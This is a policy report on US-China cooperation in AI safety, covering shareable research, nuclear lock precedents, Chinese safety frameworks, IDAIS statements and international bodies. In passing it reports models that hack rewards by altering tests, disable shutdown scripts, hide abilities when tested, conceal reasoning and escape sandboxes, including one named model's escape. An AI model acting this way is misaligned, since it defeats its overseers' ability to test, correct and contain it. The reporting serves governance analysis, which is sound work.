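Warning signs are among the safest results to share. If a laboratory finds that its models begin to hide their reasoning shortly before they try to leave a test environment, a rival can look for the same pattern in its own models without learning how to build a better one. The rival does learn that the laboratory has a model advanced enough to attempt an escape. An exact account of how the model got out is more sensitive, because it may also show how to break in.

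Sharing a test protocol can be almost harmless or quite dangerous, depending on what it tests and how much the institute hands over. The general method of a test for deception reveals little, while a full set of biological weapons questions, with the prompts that get the best answers out of a model, reveals a lot. Publishing the questions can also spoil the test, because they end up in later models' training data and inflate their scores. Institutes could share the method and keep the questions private. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early trials suggest that a laboratory can run another party's secret test on its model in a secure environment.

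Training methods are riskier to share because a rival can use them directly in its next model. One example is a fix for reward hacking, which happens when a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task, such as altering a program's tests so that faulty code passes. In October 2026 Concordia AI described how DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, reduces reward hacking in its agents. An American laboratory that adopted a fix of this kind would get agents that cheat less, and customers would pay more for them. Negative results are easier to share. If a promising method turns out to teach models to hide their misbehaviour, a country can warn others without giving them anything to build.

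A model's internals are the most sensitive thing to share. Some safety research examines a model's parameters, or weights, to find out what it has learned and whether it is concealing anything. Whoever has the weights can run the model and train its safeguards away, so no company would give a rival the weights of its best closed model for a safety study. The techniques for studying weights are less sensitive, because researchers can develop them on open-weight models. Chinese companies have released some of the best open-weight models, so Western scientists can examine advanced Chinese models without permission, while Chinese scientists cannot do the same with the leading American ones. China introduced new export controls on AI in 2026, but Concordia AI wrote in October that these did not mean the end of open-weight releases.

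Hinton's institutes would therefore find it easiest to share results that can be used to recognize when an AI is dangerous. Sharing the training methods that might make it safe would do more to help their rivals compete.

### The locks on Soviet warheads

The United States faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a warhead from working until someone enters the right code. Around 1960 many American warheads were on allied bases in Europe, where visiting members of Congress found them poorly guarded. President John F. Kennedy ordered PALs for these weapons in June 1962.

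An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States also had an interest in locks on Soviet warheads. But the design of a lock inside a weapon can reveal something about how the weapon works. In the early 1960s Washington judged the benefit worth the risk and shared basic designs for these locks, called permissive action links (PALs), with Moscow. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both sides saw the value of preventing an accidental war, and because early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

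Later administrations were more reluctant. In the early 1990s China asked for information about PALs, and the Clinton administration refused because it feared that the answer would reveal too much about the design of American warheads. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration debated whether to give PALs to Pakistan. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the administration had decided the law did not allow it, and had spent almost $100 million on other help, including helicopters, night-vision equipment and training. The Pakistanis also suspected that an American lock might contain a secret switch for disabling their weapons. Bucknall and colleagues raise the same fear of a backdoor for AI.

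Some of the people who knew the technology best thought the secrecy was a mistake. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who had promoted PALs from the start, told the newspaper that any country with nuclear weapons should get help with PALs. American scientists had already helped France in the 1970s without handing over designs. The French described their work, and the Americans told them when their approach was wrong.

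*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the George Washington University political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines why the United States shared nuclear safety technology in some cases and withheld it in others. The level of hostility doesn't explain this well, because the United States helped the Soviet Union in the early 1960s but not China in the 1990s, and the Soviet Union was a far more dangerous enemy. Ding's explanation starts from how complex the technology is. A rival that learns the idea behind a simple lock can mostly work out the rest itself. More advanced safety devices are bound up with the design of the warhead, and making them work takes tacit knowledge, which engineers learn from one another and find hard to write down. Scientists from both countries can pass it on only by working together long enough to trust each other and learn what they can safely discuss.

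Russian and American weapons laboratories built up such contacts after the Cold War and exchanged work on warhead safety. Chinese and American laboratories also began exchanges in the 1990s, but these collapsed at the end of the decade amid American accusations of nuclear espionage. Contacts later recovered, and in 2016 the two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. But strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. NTI held unofficial talks with Chinese experts at the centre in July 2026.

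Ding's account suggests that governments should start building contacts between AI scientists well before there is anything sensitive to exchange. Some of this contact is happening without governments. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 and briefed technical staff. At the time, the Trump administration was considering new disclosure rules for American companies that use Chinese models.

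The comparison with AI fails in some ways. The United States had a working lock before it decided whether to share it, but nobody has a working method for making AI benevolent. Unfinished research depends heavily on tacit knowledge, so most of it resembles the advanced warhead devices more than the simple lock. A PAL also doesn't change the force of the explosion, whereas RLHF changed how well the model performed. Finally, a PAL stops people from using a weapon that has no aims of its own, but Hinton fears a system that may work against its safeguards. A method that succeeds on one country's models could therefore fail on another's or on a later generation.

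Sharing safety research is easier for AI than it was for warheads in one respect, because companies and universities do most AI research and have been publishing it for years. Governments owned the warheads and kept nearly everything about them secret.

### What Chinese and Western researchers already share

Researchers in the United States and China co-wrote more than 46,000 papers on AI in about a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to Georgetown University data in The National's *Chart of the week* (2025). Both sides seem to benefit, judging by the finding of AlShebli, Memon and colleagues that *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*.

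Safety research partly follows the same pattern. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and it kept that position in the later years for which Bucknall and colleagues had complete data. Most American safety papers, however, have no foreign co-author. The partnership is also weaker in some fields, such as AI bias, where *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 13 joint papers between the United States and China, against 29 between the United States and Britain. Bias is among the least sensitive subjects for rivals to study together, so security concerns are unlikely to explain the difference.

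Each country also publishes a lot of research that the other can read. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, a Georgetown database, lists 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation and 6,772 with at least one at a Chinese organisation. Over those years American output grew by 66 per cent and Chinese output by 365 per cent. American articles were still cited more, with an average of 48 citations against 36 for Chinese articles.

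These totals cover AI safety broadly, while Concordia AI counts only Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety. Its May 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, gives an average of nearly 15 a month. The monthly figure had risen to around 36 by June 2025 and reached 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). A Chinese institute in Hinton's network would have a growing body of work to draw on, much of it from universities.

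Chinese companies disclose far less about the models they release. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch day (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). The companies may have tested more models privately. Still, several publish their models' weights, which are much more useful to a competitor than a safety score.

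Scientists have begun to agree on what rivals should work on together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a meeting of researchers from several regions, cites Bucknall and colleagues and lists certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas of mutual interest. The list includes some evaluations that Bucknall and colleagues considered harder to share.

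Chinese and Western researchers are already writing together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation between the two countries and discusses how each could confirm that the other keeps a safety commitment. It also considers how they could develop the necessary technology so that both trust it. The twelve co-authors include Ding and Saad Siddiqui, who led the 2025 study with Ben Bucknall.

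## Do China and Western countries mean the same thing by AI safety?

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. In English, safety usually means protection from accidents and malfunctions, and security means protection from people who intend harm. Translators of Chinese documents have to pick one or print both. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, prints both. In 2023 the first IDAIS meeting called for audits of AI developers' "information security and model safety". The Chinese text, printed below the English in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), uses *anquan* both times. German speakers can distinguish the two meanings even though *Sicherheit* covers both, so the single word matters less than what each government includes under it.

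### What anquan covers in Chinese rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, also supervises AI and treats a model's answers as a matter of *anquan* (safety or security). Companies whose recommendation systems or chatbots could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file their algorithms and a security assessment with it. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese evaluations focus more than American ones on politically sensitive content and less on capabilities that threaten national security.

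This affects even the tests for dangers that both countries fear. In 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, put hazardous chemicals under "content security" in its safety benchmark, in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. Testers who classify chemicals this way check whether the model refuses a forbidden subject. President Biden's 2023 executive order focused instead on how much a model would help someone build a weapon beyond what the internet already offers. CAICT later renamed its category "bottom lines" or "red lines", which is closer to the American idea.

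TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the broadest official list of AI dangers. TC260 is a standards committee that works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Its list ranges from made-up facts and illegal output to robots that injure people. Under supply-chain risks, it also includes certain countries' use of export controls to cut others off from chips, software and services, which no Western safety institute would accept as an AI danger. China therefore treats American limits on chip sales to it as an AI safety problem, while the United States treats them as a security measure. A joint AI safety body would have to decide early whether to discuss them.

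### Western governments have changed their vocabulary

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or freedom of speech. Days earlier, the American vice president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In June the United States turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

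The European Union kept the wider meaning. Its AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so it covers a biased hiring program as well as a dangerous model. The EU's code of practice for the largest models has a chapter called "Safety and Security", which deals with weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Europe and the United States therefore also disagree about what AI safety covers, and Europe's position on bias is closer to China's than to that of the United States.

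Political content concerns the United States too. In September 2025 the renamed American institute published tests of DeepSeek's models that measured, among other things, how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. The institute was looking for foreign propaganda, whereas the CAC wants to keep forbidden opinions out of domestic services. But each government would object to the other's test, so a common body would do best to leave both out.

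### How loss of control entered the Chinese frameworks

Hinton's network would study only loss of control, so its members would not need to agree on most of this list. The Chinese regulator has written more about loss of control each year. In the first version of its framework, in September 2024, it did not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The second version, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control".

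TC260 released the third version of the framework on 14 September 2026. It worked with research bodies and companies on the draft, including the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). This version no longer treats loss of control as only a distant scenario. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities when they recognised a test, or broke out of an isolated environment into real systems. The preface adds that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people need to watch whether this could outpace their ability to foresee and control it. Most of these concerns are similar to those in Hinton's Shanghai speech.

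The framework has limited force. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the second version as non-binding but a possible preview of technical standards and even regulations. The law scholar Wen Yuheng said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the third version is not mandatory either, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. That version makes promoting innovation its first priority. Joint guidelines that the CAC issued in May 2026 are more specific. They tell developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and they give users the final say over an agent's decisions.

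Chinese institutions also disagree about how urgent the problem is. Around the end of 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #24*). In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI might pursue aims that conflict with human expectations, and that humanity might not survive this. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest warning of its kind from a publication of such standing. Others read it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and the *Qiushi* article does not call for slowing down.

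### China's safety institutions

The China AI Safety and Development Association, the coalition that stands in for a Chinese AI safety institute, debuted at the Paris summit in February 2025. According to Concordia AI, its first major public activity after that was a three-hour session at the Shanghai conference in July. At that session Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Soon afterwards, a commentator in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* expected WAICO, the cooperation organisation planned for Shanghai, to replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety. WAICO now has a founding agreement, and TC260's new framework lists it as a platform for international cooperation. A foreign institute looking for a Chinese partner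 in late 2026 therefore has reason to ask which of the two to approach.

Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. In December 2024, seventeen signed safety commitments that CAICT manages, and five more, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo, joined when the association released a revised version in July 2025. The signatories promise to have safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about their models. The revised version includes commitments to assess misuse in high-risk settings and take part in international exchanges. It also drops an earlier mention of agents, the technology that worried regulators most a year later.

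CAICT published summaries of 43 common practices online, but Concordia AI found them generic, with no detail on what any individual company does. The scarcity of published test results in 2026 suggests that the promises have not made companies much more open. CAICT has also published selectively. Its earlier benchmark covered items such as a model's "appeal for power", but its May 2025 update gave results only for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). All fifteen models it tested had a hallucination rate above 10 per cent.

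More detail is available from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI that covers seven dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- manipulation of people
- AI research that runs without human control
- deception
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

Each danger has a red line and, before it, a yellow line that gives early warning. The laboratory had explained the idea in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). A model below the yellow line needs only basic testing, and one above it needs stricter safeguards. The "45°" is the angle of the line on a graph where safety and capability rise at the same rate.

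The laboratory then tested 18 leading models against these lines. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), none crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. For biology and chemistry, the testers could not rule out that most models were already in the yellow zone. Many models had a lot of dangerous knowledge and weak safeguards. The testers said limits in their methods may have affected the results' accuracy.

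Those results are for models from mid-2025. In August 2026 Concordia AI announced that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. That month Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the sandbox Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it in. One Chinese developer, Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), has since gone beyond the shared commitments. In November 2026 it and Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

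### What the two countries' documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of Chinese and American texts. In April 2024 they gathered 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards, company white papers and the reports companies publish with new models. Researchers who read both languages went through them line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or type of rule each discusses. Two of them then separately judged how far the countries agree on each subject and settled their disagreements by discussion.

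| Agreement | On risks | On ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
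| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; trial schemes |

Agreement is strongest on subjects where it is easy, such as reliability, since no government wants unreliable software. A common definition of reliability would help companies that sell abroad more than it would help anyone prevent a takeover. The subjects in the middle row are closer to what a safety body would do, but there the texts differ on specifics. Both countries want models tested before and after release, but they want different tests. American documents present outside auditors as desirable in themselves, while Chinese documents present them as an option for companies that can't do the assessment themselves. TC260 mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft of a standard but removed the mention from a later draft.

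Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in China about loss of control, such as models that copy themselves or evade human oversight, but much more discussion of it in the United States. Their finding is now out of date, because they collected their documents before the first Chinese framework appeared, and much of the American evidence came from Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Since then the Chinese regulator has included loss of control in three successive frameworks, while Trump has publicly dismissed such fears. A comparison of government texts from late 2026 could well find more about the subject in the Chinese ones, though American companies would still have published far more about it than Chinese companies.

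The researchers did not measure how consistently different readers would sort the same passage, and a text cannot show how officials apply it. The researchers also left out international declarations, because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) includes such declarations. It collects American, Chinese and joint statements about extreme risks, such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which both governments acknowledged that AI may create "unintended issues of control". This collection shows that people on both sides have voiced the fear, but not how common it is.

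### What scientists from both sides have signed

Scientists have agreed on much more than their governments have. The four IDAIS meetings produced statements in English and Chinese, each more specific than the last about the danger or the remedy.

Nineteen people signed the first statement, at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023. The conveners were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The signatories asked governments to register powerful models, and developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety. They also wanted red lines that, if crossed, would force the immediate shutdown of an AI system and all its copies. That last demand is hard to apply to open-weight models, since nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. The statement also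 called for a global network of safety research institutions, almost two years before Hinton proposed one in Shanghai.

In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed specific red lines. No AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Hinton joined the signatories at this meeting, as did Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang.

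The Venice statement of September 2024 dealt with institutions. Its signatories declared AI safety a global public good and wanted developers to prove to their own country's authorities that a system will not cross the red lines. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, states could enforce common standards by making access to their markets depend on compliance. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also calls for independent research on ways to verify safety claims. Its signatories included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic.

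The group's earlier writing was mainly about the future, but at its July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, the scientists stated that some existing systems already show the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. They asked for red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards, and for research on AI that is safe by design. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Yao, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese company StepFun.

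None of these statements binds a government, a company or even the people who signed it. In 2023 Zhang signed the demand for a third of research budgets, but at a forum in Shanghai nine months later he proposed 10 per cent, according to Concordia AI's summary of the event. Governments can also take part in scientific work without accepting its conclusions. China is among more than 30 countries and organisations that nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the advisers gave only technical feedback, and the report endorses no policy.

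The statements have more influence than their legal status suggests, at least in China. Senior Chinese officials received the scientists after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings. Five of the seven dangers in Shanghai AI Lab's framework correspond closely to the red lines from Beijing, and researchers from the laboratory signed the Venice statement. In the 2026 framework, TC260 promises to study common principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. None of this proves that IDAIS was the cause, because the same ideas were circulating in Western companies at the time. There is less evidence of influence in the United States, although at least as many American scientists took part.

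Sheehan suggested at the same forum in 2024 that agreement between leaders may have to come last. He recommended "safety in parallel", in which experts from the two countries compare methods and each country then improves its own practice. This approach fits Hinton's network and requires very little from a sceptical president, but the experts must be able to compare their results.

### Why two honest tests can disagree

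At that forum, Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, listed some of the difficulties of testing AI models. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's answers. Testers may examine a bare model or the whole product, with its filters and tools. They also have to decide what to compare the result with, since a model that repeats what a web search would find adds little danger. Meserole and Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Lab both called for international cooperation on testing. Meserole also wanted a "shared vocabulary", because testers mean different things by common terms such as red-teaming.

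A made-up example shows how much these choices matter. Two institutes test the same model to find out whether it could help someone with dangerous work in biology, and both use the same 200 questions about solving problems in a laboratory.

| How the institute runs the test | Questions answered | Correct answers | Score out of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, in English | 160 | 88 | 44% |
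| Ordinary model, in Chinese | 180 | 90 | 45% |
| Safeguards removed, in English | 200 | 112 | 56% |
| The same, told to reason step by step | 200 | 124 | 62% |
| The same, with a tool for searching scientific papers | 200 | 146 | 73% |

Suppose both institutes set their warning threshold at 60 per cent. One tests the ordinary model and reports 44 per cent, well below the threshold. The other removes the safeguards, lets the model reason and gives it a search tool, then reports 73 per cent. Neither has made a mistake, because the first measured what a member of the public can get out of the product and the second what the model could do for a determined user who had got around its safeguards.

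The ordinary model's two scores are almost identical because two differences between the languages nearly cancel out. In Chinese the model has weaker safeguards, refusing only 20 questions instead of 40, but it also has weaker knowledge, getting 50 per cent of its answers right instead of 55. An institute that left refusals out of the calculation would report 55 per cent for English and 50 per cent for Chinese, and would rate the model as more dangerous in English.

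The choice of threshold can reverse the verdict again. If a model fails only when it beats the average expert, and experts score 70 per cent, this model passes when it reasons step by step, with a score of 62. It fails only with the search tool, when it scores 73. A third institute might compare the model with people who have only a search engine. If they score 68 per cent, even the model's top score is only 5 points above what people can already do without it.

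The different meanings of *anquan* affect how evaluators test models. An evaluator who thinks of biology as forbidden content will test the ordinary model and count refusals, while one who thinks of it as a national security threat will remove the safeguards and count correct answers. The higher scores a model gets without safeguards are the relevant ones for most leading Chinese models, because these are open-weight and their safeguards are easy to remove. A Chinese institute could measure such scores on a closed American model only if the company provided a version without safeguards, which is hard to imagine.

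Institutes could solve much of this without agreeing on a definition of safety. They could agree in advance on the prompts, tools, languages and treatment of refusals, or publish the full table of results instead of one score. Joint exercises among Western and Asian institutes have begun to work on such questions. Thresholds are harder to agree on because a threshold is a judgement about how much danger a country will accept. China wants an equal role in setting AI standards, according to *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026). If the UK or the US chose a threshold and then asked China to sign up to it, China might well refuse, even if its own scientists would have chosen the same one.

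## Which international bodies already deal with AI safety, and who takes part?

China and the West could settle such thresholds only in a forum that includes both. Governments have set up several forums on AI safety since 2023. The table shows the position of the two main powers in each as of December 2026.

| Body | What it does | China | United States | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
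| AI summits | Leaders and ministers meet and sign voluntary declarations | Signed three of four | Signed three of four | Four declarations, from 2023 to 2026 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Compares and improves ways of testing AI | Not a member | Member | Three joint tests and guidance for evaluators |
| International AI Safety Report | Scientists review the evidence on risks | Backed both editions | Backed the first edition only | Editions in January 2025 and February 2026 |
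| UN scientific panel | Scientists review the evidence on benefits and risks | Voted for it | Voted against it | A preliminary report in July 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments and others discuss AI governance | Sent an ambassador | Sent an adviser | A summary by the co-chairs |

Other groups have a narrower membership. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, runs a reporting scheme for AI developers called the Hiroshima AI Process, but China is not a member. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the G7 leaders did not mention the scheme in the texts they adopted in June 2026. China's project, WAICO, has 29 founding signatories, none of them Western.

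### The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

China attended the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, at the British government's invitation. At the summits since then, Britain and China have both signed the main declaration only once, in New Delhi.

| Summit | Signatories of the widest declaration | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
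| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley, the governments issued a declaration and agreed to support a scientific review of AI's risks, which became the International AI Safety Report. Britain and the United States also each announced an AI safety institute.

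The most specific text came from Seoul, where ministers promised to work on thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. One of their examples was a model that could evade human oversight. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement. The Chinese company Zhipu, however, was among the 16 developers that promised in Seoul to define such thresholds for their own models and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below them.

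The ministers meant to return to the subject in Paris, but the French hosts widened the agenda to include jobs, culture and AI in the public interest, and the Paris statement contains no thresholds. China signed it, but Britain and the United States refused. Britain said that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

Both powers endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The first count was 88 signatories, which Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two international organisations. Vikaspedia, an Indian public information site, gives a total of 91, so a few more may have joined later. The declaration covers economic growth, science, skills and wider access to AI as well as safety. According to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026),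 the signatories made no concrete commitments to regulate AI, and critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public.

This probably made it easier for Washington to sign. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office and led the American delegation, told the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also welcomed the meetings' shift from safety to "action" and then to "impact". He advised other countries against international efforts that are purely symbolic or that take away their self-determination. The American signature in New Delhi is therefore weak evidence that the United States would join a body with any power over its companies.

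### The network of AI safety institutes

In Seoul, a smaller group of leaders agreed to link their safety institutes. Ten members founded the network in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It is the closest existing body to the network Hinton later proposed, but China is not a member, and the members mostly study how to test models.

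At first the members also planned to work together on AI-generated fakes and on methods for assessing risk. In December 2025 they renamed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the change as a response to the pace of AI development. The change also suited the American member, which had dropped the word "safety" from its own name six months earlier. In October 2026 that institute changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The network only measures AI and doesn't require its members to regulate it, which may be why the United States, whose government dislikes regulation, has stayed in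 this network while rejecting others.

The members have run three joint tests:

- In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to make things up when summarising a text.
- In early 2025 members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin. The models' safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and the testers found that people still had to check the verdicts when another AI model did the scoring.
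- In July 2025 they tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The main purpose was to learn how to test agents, and one lesson was that evaluators should examine the steps an agent takes as well as the result.

These exercises addressed the problem that two careful institutes can test the same model and get different scores. They did not show how dangerous the leading models are. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers how to define what a test is for, choose the benchmark, keep settings and scoring rules comparable, and draw out a model's best performance. The members plan to work on agents next.

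In a separate paper, the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible about their methods but hold back questions on weapons, cyberattack data and successful jailbreaks. A network that included China could use the same rule. The rule would be easier to apply to joint tests like the first two, which used open-weight models. A Chinese institute would have learned no secrets by taking part in those.

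The British announcement does not mention China. The network's history probably explains part of China's absence. The network grew out of the leaders' session in Seoul, which did not include China, and it began three months before China's coalition of safety institutions appeared. But timing alone cannot explain the absence, because Kenya became a founding member without having announced any details of an institute, and the Chinese coalition has still not joined.

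Chinese evaluators can read and follow the network's public guidance, but they had no part in writing it. In July 2026 the Chinese state think tank CAICT launched its own international initiative at a UN meeting in Geneva. According to Tanner and colleagues, it invites organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity. If Western institutes stay out of it, as China has stayed out of theirs, the two groups could end up with separate testing methods.

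### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio has chaired the scientific review that governments agreed on at Bletchley from the start. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025. Thirty countries backed it, including China and the United States, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. President Trump had taken office nine days before publication, so the American support dated from the Biden administration.

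About 100 experts worked on the second edition, which appeared in February 2026. They found that AI had improved faster than many experts expected and that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially. They also found that methods of managing those risks were improving but still insufficient. China, Britain and the EU backed this edition too, but Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to do so.

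Backing the report means little more than nominating an adviser, so the American withdrawal made little difference to the science. But the report lost a channel into the government with jurisdiction over the most frontier developers.

### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 a UN General Assembly resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's scientists publish a yearly assessment, which member states discuss at the Dialogue.

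The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, for three years. It usually approves such lists without a vote, but the United States demanded one and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained; Ukraine did so because of the Russian expert on the list. China voted in favour, as did America's allies in Europe and Asia, according to Newsday. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, while the Chinese delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Capacity-building means helping poorer countries get the computers, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI.

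Two of the 40 members are from the United States and two from China. All serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government, so the panel kept its American scientists despite the American vote. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The resolution bars the panel from studying military AI.

The members wrote their first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in about three months. They estimate that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. They also write that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading models are getting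 better at recognising when someone is testing them. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

The report represents a broad consensus, though no member had to endorse every sentence. At the launch on 1 July, Ressa described its findings as the minimum that all the members agree on. That minimum includes loss of control, which matters for Hinton's argument. Scientists from China and the West had already signed statements about loss of control at the IDAIS meetings, but on their own behalf. This time, scientists from both were working for a body that 117 governments had voted to appoint.

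### Why the panel makes no recommendations

The panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and the co-chairs held to this firmly when journalists pressed them at the launch, according to a United Nations transcript. In June the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, and it had lifted the order the night before the launch. Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before their release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's role, though he said its members were well aware of the issue.

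His reason was that evidence suffers when it is mixed with preferences. He gave the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summaries governments approve line by line after much political wrangling. Ressa added that both Washington and Beijing can use a report without prescriptions. A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that climate scientists had spent decades describing their problem, and that description alone had not worked. Bengio replied that the Global Dialogue existed to find agreement on policy, and that he and his colleagues were free to campaign in their own names.

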